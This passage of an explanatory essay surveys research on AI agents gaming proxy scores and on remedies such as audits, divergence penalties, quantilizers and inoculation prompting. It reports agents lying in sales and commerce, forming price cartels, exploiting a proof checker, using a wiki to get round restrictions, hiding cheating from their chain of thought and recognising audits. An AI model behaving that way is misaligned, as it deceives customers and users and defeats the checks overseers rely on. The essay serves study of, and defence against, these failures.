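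The patrol table assumes that taking care lowers an agent's score. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something similar with two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to write more like the majority's choice. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new subjects for each task.

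The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | What GPT-4o looked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
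| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and the encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all five measures, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

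The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was, because two of its three comparisons combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from one training method and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the other. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain with 188.6% more disinformation, describe one model trained in one way.

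The relative increases also start from low rates. With one message per product, Llama's 14.0% rise is from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be chance. Some of the flagged errors were small, such as a post that put the deaths in a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78.

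The best evidence that winning an audience does not always reward deception comes from Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less false under both training methods. A designer therefore has to check whether deception is rewarded in each case. It is more likely to be rewarded when the audience cannot check what it is told. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so when a trained model invented a "soft and flexible silicone material" for a watch case, the invention could only help the pitch.

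Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's pitch, choosing it in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But the test measured persuasion and did not separate honest pitches from misleading ones.

During training, each model competed only against its own drafts. A single developer tuning a model on customer ratings might get the same result without any competitors. The experiment therefore supports the assumption that telling the truth can lower a model's score, but it doesn't show how much worse a real rival would make the problem.

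### Vending machines that lie and fix prices

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, built Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which usually four language-model agents run competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate and tries to maximise its own profit. The agents set prices, see each other's prices and stock, and can email each other. Their instructions neither encourage nor forbid misconduct.

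Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study by researchers at Harvard Business School and Andon Labs. They ran 20 models, either alone or four to a market. Agents justified refusing refunds by calling defects normal variation or by inventing company policies. In one market, three agents formed a price cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices.

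Refusing refunds and forming a cartel are different problems. Refusing a refund saves money whether or not anyone else is selling, so it is ordinary specification gaming of a profit target. The agents also had to pay for the text they generated, and some stopped considering refund requests to save that money. A cartel needs rivals, and it harms customers by ending competition between those rivals. Competition helps customers when they can see what they are getting, as with the price on a machine. They can't see a refund policy until something goes wrong, so competition puts less pressure on a business to have a good one.

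Suppose two agents each earn 10 a month if they collude on a high price and 5 a month if they compete. An agent that undercuts the other earns 15 for one month, and then they compete permanently. If income a month from now is worth δ times as much as income today, colluding is worth 10/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Colluding is worth at least as much as undercutting if δ is at least 0.5. Agents should therefore collude more when they give more weight to future income and can detect and punish a price cut.

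In experiments, AI pricing agents have colluded to keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes agents that had not been told to collude but kept prices high, partly because they expected retaliation. Small changes to the prompt affected how high prices went. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents raised prices 22% above the benchmark with one model and 57% with another. An explicit instruction not to collude lowered prices sharply in most settings, and a patient pair's prices ended 29% below the benchmark. Pairing a large model with a small one did not by itself prevent collusion, because the small one could follow the large one's price.

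In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) measured misconduct among the vending agents in 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years and 13 models. A language model classified each email, and a program checked its factual claims against the simulator's records. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Every run had some. False claims accounted for about 65% of the misaligned emails and collusion for about 21%.

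Eugene Soltes, the Harvard study's first author, told the Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate. That description fits the cartels better than the false claims. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 218 of the emails they flagged. The summaries confirmed a bad intention in 33 of these emails, mostly cases of collusion, and in none of the 131 with false claims. Summaries can omit a motive, but many of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries, which an agent with poor records could get wrong by mistake.

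An agent's odds of sending a rival a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if any of the rival's last five emails to it had been misaligned. For an agent that would otherwise misbehave in 12.6% of its emails, that means about 19%. The odds were higher by a similar factor when stock was low, but when other models classified the emails, this link was weaker and could be due to chance. Li and colleagues found no effect of falling revenue, and misconduct became rarer as the year went on. These are correlations, so they don't establish that one misaligned email causes another.

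Models that were better at running a business were not generally more dishonest. Among 12 models, the correlation between how well a model did when running a business alone and how often it sent misaligned emails was −0.07. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. We also can't tell from profit earned alone whether honesty costs money when a model has rivals. In a later run, Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The best earner can therefore be dishonest, though the dishonesty may have contributed little to its earnings.

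### A race to prove theorems

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes a contest that Google DeepMind set up among 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Clark's *Import AI 472* and Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026) both discuss the paper. The researchers gave the agents 71 mathematical problems, from easy exercises to open conjectures. The agents could post on a noticeboard, send private messages and read every accepted proof in a shared library. A program checked each submission, and the first accepted answer closed the problem to everyone else, so one dishonest agent could harm all the others. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that cheats would get no credit.

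In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one found a flaw that made the checking program accept false proofs. Others learned the trick from the library and messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

Nine agents readily used the exploit, and five more adopted it after hesitating. Another 24 refused and objected, while 62 never noticed it. Among the 38 agents that knew about it, objectors outnumbered cheats 24 to 14. This majority made no difference because an honest agent could not keep a problem open once another agent had closed it.

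Clark gives several reasons why the five late converts began to cheat. They had seen false proofs accepted and concluded that the threat in their instructions would not be carried out. They had also lost problems to agents that cheated with a fraction of the effort. Only these losses depend on rivalry, since an agent working alone could also learn that nobody enforces a rule. The nine early exploiters cheated without first falling behind. Repeating the experiment with problems left open after the first accepted proof would help to separate the two reasons.

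Cheating can also spread among agents that help each other. Clark reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki during a web-search task. They had permission only to read the internet, but they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. In both cases, the cheating needed a shared channel to spread.

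Agents used the same channels to object. One agent discovered the false proofs after losing a difficult problem, warned others, filed bug reports and stopped work in protest. Several agents proposed sound fixes to the checking program. But nobody was reading the reports as they arrived, and the agents could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem. At least one objector suspected that the exercise was an alignment test, so it might have behaved differently elsewhere.

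The patrol contest shows how reliable such exposure has to be. Suppose the manager catches a careless agent with probability q and then gives the contract to the other agent, unless both are caught. Carelessness then improves an agent's chance of winning only if q is below 50%, whatever the other agent does. With ten agents competing for one contract, each has a 10% chance of winning if all are careful. If just one is careless, it wins whenever the manager fails to catch it, so the manager would have to catch it at least 90% of the time to remove its advantage.

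More rivals therefore increase the temptation, but also the number of agents that could report carelessness. If nine rivals each notice and report the careless agent independently, each needs only a 23% chance of doing so for the manager to hear of it 90% of the time. A single rival would need a 50% chance, and the manager would then hear of it half the time. In DeepMind's run, 24 of the 100 agents objected, but there was nobody to act on their complaints. Extra rivals help less if they are copies of one model, because they may all overlook the same flaw. The manager must also be able to check a complaint, or rivals could gain by making false ones.

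### What a rating measures

Developers often compare agents by having them play each other and calculating a rating from the results. The rating is a signal of a hidden category, such as strategic skill, but it also depends on the agent's opponents.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. The competition was meant to measure social and strategic reasoning. Its rating system, TrueSkill, estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and changes the estimate more after a surprising result. The organisers audited the final stage to see what the ratings reflected.

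| Game | Games with at least one error | What the ranking mainly reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields) | 8.5% | Strategy |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 0% | Strategy |
| Codenames (giving a teammate one-word clues) | 38.6% | Strategy and avoiding illegal clues |
| Secret Mafia (finding hidden enemies by discussion) | 50.3% | Surviving other agents' errors |

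The clean record in the prisoner's dilemma is partly artificial, because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked small model made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129. An opponent's error ended play in 61 games. For the leading models, games that were cut short lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a full game, which left little time for deception.

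Errors like these can make a mediocre player look strong. If forfeits count as wins, an agent whose opponents forfeit 47% of its games and who wins half of the rest by luck would win 73.5% overall. The organisers suggest not relying on a ranking to measure strategy when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical broken-off game ends before half its expected length.

Following the rules did not put agents at a disadvantage in this competition. The team In2AI came first across the other three games in both the small-model and the unrestricted division. Its agent caused no errors in Colonel Blotto and only four in 69 games of Codenames, where an illegal clue ends the game. Rule-abiding agents should do well wherever a program reliably detects and penalizes violations, which the theorem checker failed to do.

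A good rating against one set of opponents may also not carry over to another. Several teams found that their agents had learned to exploit the particular opponents they trained against. In Colonel Blotto, one team's agents had overfitted to specific troop allocations.

An agent can win a game without using the skill being tested, even when every player follows the rules. In the game Among Us, a few impostors try to kill their crewmates without being identified, and the crew meets to discuss suspicions and vote players out. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models to see whether the winning impostors had deceived anyone. At fixed points in each meeting, players had to state their beliefs about who the impostors were, so Mirakhor could measure whether an impostor had changed those beliefs.

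Crewmates' win-based ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with their ability to detect impostors, while impostors' ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deception. Impostors' ratings correlated more strongly with survival, at 0.47, but survival still accounts for only about 22% of the variation. An impostor can survive by staying out of sight, by timing its kills well or because the crew votes badly.

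Mirakhor concludes that the ratings don't reflect deception at all, which is a little too strong. With 20 models in the comparison, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.6. Every model also scored below zero on the measure of deception when it played against copies of itself. If none of them deceives well, there is little difference in skill for the ratings to reflect, and the correlation could rise once some models get better at deception.

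For now, a developer who used impostor ratings to decide which models were too deceptive to release could approve a model that lies convincingly but plays the rest of the game badly.

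## Choosing a remedy and judging whether it worked

A remedy for one fault often does nothing for another. The gridworld agents that Çağatan and Zhao trained kept their shortcuts despite direct training, exploration prompts and finer credit for individual steps. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its output, changed almost nothing at a weight of 0.01 and made the models incoherent at 0.1. All of these methods help an agent find reward, but the main fault here was in the reward itself.

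A designer should therefore start by finding out where the link between signal and category broke.

| What the designer observes | Likely fault | Remedies to try |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is often wrong even before anyone acts on it | Poor measure | Add signals, or pay for direct checks on a random sample |
| Quality rises with the score at first, then falls | Too much optimisation pressure | Stop early, penalise unusual behaviour, or choose at random among good options |
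| The scoring is correct, but the agent fails when signal and category disagree | Wrongly learned rule | Add training cases where they disagree |
| The signal fails after people learn how the agent uses it | Opponent | Make faking more costly, or rely on the signal less |

If several faults occur together, it usually makes sense to fix the measure first, because the designer needs it to tell whether the other remedies work.

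### Improving the measure

A new signal helps most if it catches cases that the existing one misses. In the 1,000-room building, suitcases stand outside 30 strangers' rooms and 6 residents' rooms. Suppose that within each group, people with suitcases lock their doors as often as people without them. A patrol that checks every room with a locked door or a suitcase finds 93 strangers instead of 90, and disturbs about 185 residents instead of 180. If missing a stranger (m) does ten times as much harm as disturbing a resident (d), the total harm falls from 280d to about 255d.

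Developers can also combine several reward models. *Mitigations for Reward Hacking* describes two cautious ways to do this. One subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from their average, and the other uses the lowest score. Suppose an honest answer scores 6, 6 and 7 from three models, while an answer that exploits two of them scores 10, 10 and 2. The plain average favours the exploit by 7.3 to 6.3. Subtracting one standard deviation favours the honest answer by 5.9 to 3.6, and using the lowest score favours it by 6 to 2. Neither method catches an answer that exploits all three models, which can easily happen if they learned from the same data.

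Sometimes the designer can replace the measure. Having the hospital software predict both health and cost removed most of the racial disparity in its scores.

If no better signal is available, evaluators can correct the total by directly checking a random sample. Suppose a coding agent's programs pass the tests in 9,500 of 10,000 tasks. Engineers review 200 of the passing programs, chosen at random, and find that 20 don't do what the user asked. If every program that failed the tests is also wrong, the agent completed about 8,550 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8,150 to 8,950. The sample doesn't show which of the other 9,300 passing programs are faulty, so those faults remain unfixed.

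### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

A measure that works in ordinary cases may fail only when an agent optimizes it hard. The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues can guard against this, but it gives up some reward. They also found that Goodhart's law did less damage when agents gave little weight to later rewards.

A designer who can audit a sample during training could instead stop when audited quality levels off. The timing doesn't have to be exact. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, stopping when d is 20% below or above its value at the peak loses only 4% of the greatest possible gain. Early stopping doesn't help if optimising the proxy makes outcomes worse from the start.

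An agent can also choose at random among good options. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions in a base distribution of ordinary behaviour by the proxy, then draws one at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from ordinary behaviour.

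Quantilizing helps in the coding example, where a grader fault triggered by one program in 1,000 was enough to spoil the choice of the top scorer. If the agent instead picks at random from the top 1%, about one pick in ten is a program that triggered the fault, and average quality is about 1.7. That average hardly changes whether the agent chooses from 1,000 programs or 10,000. If the grader had no fault, the quantilizer would do worse than picking the top scorer among 10,000 programs, averaging 1.9 instead of 2.7.

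The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q at 1% could cause one up to 100 times as often, or one time in ten.

### Two penalties for unusual behaviour

Developers more often rely on the KL penalty for departing from the original behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the chi-squared divergence instead:

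χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

P is the new policy and Q is the base policy, as in the KL formula. This penalty is very sensitive to actions that were rare under the base policy because it divides by Q(x).

| Change in behaviour | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A common action rises from 50% to 70% | 0.082 | 0.16 |
| A rare action rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 100 |

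The KL penalty treats these changes as equal, even though the designer has often seen the common action and almost never seen the rare one, perhaps locking residents' doors with a passkey. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and this square root is still 25 times as large for the rare action.

They also recommend comparing how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as what they do there, because slight changes at each step can add up to a very different outcome. In their experiments, the chi-squared penalty generally prevented reward hacking better than the KL penalty did.

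Both penalties preserve the base policy's faults, and both can discourage excellent but unusual actions. The chi-squared penalty is also harder to estimate because it depends heavily on actions that the base policy almost never took.

Small KL penalties have often failed to stop language models from cheating. Çağatan and Zhao's agents learned their shortcuts despite a KL penalty of 0.01. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to cheat under most of these settings. With the highest penalty, one 32-billion-parameter model more often cheated without mentioning it in its chain of thought, so a penalty could make cheating harder to notice without stopping it.

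A language model assigns a probability to each word of the task description as well as to each word of its answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes only in the task description's probabilities, which leaves the model free to change its answers. This may work better than penalising changes in the answers. On three tasks, it kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Three tasks are too few to show that the method would work in a large training run.

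### Adding cases that break the link

An agent that has learned to follow the signal needs training cases where the signal and the category disagree. A small share of these cases was enough in CoinRun, but some of the maze games needed a larger share.

Adding good examples is not enough if they leave the misleading link intact. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and all other dishes were safe.

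When 20% of the recipes in its training data were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. None of the training mixtures contained a safe fish recipe, which would have made fish a less reliable sign of poison.

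Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but this rose to 25% when a prompt asked for the answers in a code template. In another test, the researchers trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The second stage reduced misaligned answers in the code template to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the template.

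After adding training data, a designer should repeat the decorrelation test with the original cue present. That requires knowing the cue, and a designer who doesn't know which training examples were bad may have trouble guessing it.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer who suspects that training rewards a shortcut, but can't remove it, can use *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training instructions to permit or even request the shortcut. For example, a model told to pass the tests by any means is following instructions when it writes special cases for the tests. Training can then reinforce this behavior without also teaching the model to ignore what users want. The developer removes the instruction when deploying the model.

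Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on models that learned by imitating examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model entirely on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after this training than before. The researchers think it learned useful things, such as code syntax, without learning to cheat.

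They also tested a misleading signal. Their training set of restaurant reviews gave high ratings to every review that mentioned ambience and low ratings to all the others, and the test set reversed the pattern. When the training prompt included an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience, the model relied on that cue much less in the test. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

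The effect can be selective. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they stated in the training prompt that the model always spoke Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

Anthropic applied inoculation to models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in its production coding environments. In November 2025 it reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that it had started using the method to train Claude, according to Dubiński and colleagues. But the inoculated models still cheated on the coding tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts removed the misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

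Later tests have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models, which learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned in other ways. In their inoculation test, average misalignment was highest with the prompt that asked the model to hack, the opposite of what Anthropic found. They say that low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another case in which cheating did not lead to severe misconduct, so there may sometimes be little for inoculation to prevent.

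Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer benefit from inoculation in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using five training runs for each condition. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more willing to misbehave elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone or framing a colleague. Inoculated models cheated too, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The experiment covers only one model and one training environment.

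Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model described reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged, so a developer who judged the remedy by asking the model about its beliefs would have thought it had worked. But once the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

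Inoculation is sensitive to wording. On a mathematics task, Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt telling the model to "respond" as if the user's solution was correct was much less effective than one telling it to "behave" that way. They got better results from prompts that described the bad behaviour precisely, but writing such prompts requires knowing in advance how the model will cheat. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts have nevertheless worked well in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts.

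The suppressed behaviour can also return. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against a dataset that taught it to adopt Hitler's persona. Without the inoculation prompt, the model almost never gave its name as Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the prompt was restored, the inoculated model gave that name nearly every time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A different inoculation prompt had far fewer triggers, so this effect varies a lot.

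Those models learned from fixed examples, and the problem seems smaller under conditions closer to Anthropic's. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions. Under its training prompt, it then gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training text, and 11.6% if it had written the text itself. Including reasoning in the training data also helped. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so the risk there remains uncertain.

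Researchers disagree about why inoculation works. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that even an arbitrary prompt can confine a habit to situations where that prompt appears. This can't fully explain Wichers and colleagues' results, because their unrelated prompts worked much less well than the relevant ones. Commenting on a post about the paper, a member of their project suggests that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen its tendency to cheat.

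A developer who uses inoculation should test the model without the training prompt, with it, and with prompts that resemble or contradict it. Good behaviour in the first test alone could mean the model has merely tied the bad behaviour to the prompt.

### Making a signal harder to fake

If strangers leave their doors open to avoid the patrol, training the agent on more locked doors won't help. An alternative is to make each stranger lose more by leaving a door open. In the earlier calculation, the patrol finds about six more strangers for each extra unit of that loss.

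A remedy has to burden mainly the people who want to deceive. If doors locked automatically, strangers would find it hard to leave them open, but every resident's door would lock too, so a locked door would no longer indicate anything. A stricter standard can also hurt honest people, like the families who had to buy books that nobody would read.

Giving the signal less weight is often easier. The robust rules in the Kenyan experiment did this with text messages. The designer has to keep to the lower weight even when the signal looks reliable.

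### Comparing the score with audited cases

A successful remedy can make the score fall. If the careless patrol agent starts asking the front desk about locked doors, as its careful rival did, it checks fewer rooms and does less harm. A manager who looks only at the number of rooms checked might reverse the change.

The designer should therefore apply the same thorough check to a random sample of cases from before the change and a new random sample from after it. Suppose a coding agent's pass rate falls from 95% to 90% after a remedy, but engineers who check 400 programs from each period find that the share that are correct rises from 80% to 86%. The estimated improvement is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points. With only 200 programs in each sample, the same percentages would give an interval that includes zero.

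The second sample has to be fresh because an agent can improve on the cases used to select it without improving elsewhere. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Wang, 2026) describes agents that edited their own settings for buying products in a simulated shop. A language model proposed the edits, and the system kept an edit only if it raised the average reward on 20 tasks set aside from training. Across six runs, the selection score rose by 0.0064, but performance on 60 separate tasks fell by 0.0486. The 20 tasks had become a target because the system used them to judge every edit, even though it had never trained on them.

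Wang calls the study's evidence directional because it used two random seeds per setting, one language model and one family of tasks. Wang also argues that noise could not produce opposite changes of this size, but gives no error bars. In a typical run the average reward was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the standard error for 60 tasks could be as high as 0.05, about as large as the reported fall. Pooling six runs would reduce the standard error, but by less if they used the same tasks.

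The smaller figure is also hard to reconcile with Wang's records, in which 17 accepted edits across six runs raised the selection score by an average of about 0.042 each. The numbers are therefore weak evidence that the agents got worse, though the comparison is worth copying.

Wang also uses this comparison to explain why an agent stops improving. If the system stops accepting edits, the language model has run out of useful proposals. If it keeps accepting edits while performance on separate tasks stays flat, doing well on the selection tasks no longer indicates real improvement. The designer then needs new test cases more than new ideas for edits.

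### When an audit becomes a target

An audit produces another score that the agent or its developer could try to exploit, but aiming for a score does no harm if it measures the right thing. If auditors choose cases at random after the agent has finished, the agent can't tell which ones they will check. If they can also reliably establish the category of each case they check, the agent can only improve its expected score by doing better across all the cases.

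This protection fails if the agent can recognise an audit in advance, as agents could in the Absent Supervisor game. Announcing an audit in the prompt, or always using the same kind of task for audits, gives an agent a similar cue. Sampling from ordinary work after the agent has submitted it is safer.

Random selection also doesn't help when auditors can be fooled. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera would have looked successful whichever trials the evaluators chose. If auditors review 5% of programs and detect 80% of the cheating they review, they catch 4% of all cheating. If each undetected cheat then gains the agent 1 point, the penalty for each detected one must exceed 24 points for cheating to lower the agent's expected score.

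Even a large penalty may teach the agent to evade the auditors, a risk that *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also raises. Developers should therefore keep some audits out of training, and these should preferably use a different method of checking from the audits used in training.

Developers can also overfit to an audit that no agent ever sees. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents that all write correct programs 85% of the time, and audits 200 programs from each. By luck, the highest-scoring agent will appear to be right about 90% of the time. If the developer uses the audit to choose that agent and then reports the 90%, the report will overstate the agent's accuracy. Auditing the chosen agent on 200 new programs would give an unbiased estimate, averaging 85%.

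Auditors, whether people or programs, also need to be independent of the agent. Wang proves that a mathematical guarantee of improvement no longer applies if a self-improving system can change its own test set. Such a system might still improve, but a rising score would not establish that it had.

For the patrol, a guard could wait until the agent files its nightly report, then pick rooms at random and check the occupants against the tenant register and guest list. Locking more doors would not help the agent in this audit, because the guard checks only who is in the rooms. A stranger with a convincing false identity would still pass, even if the guard checked more rooms.
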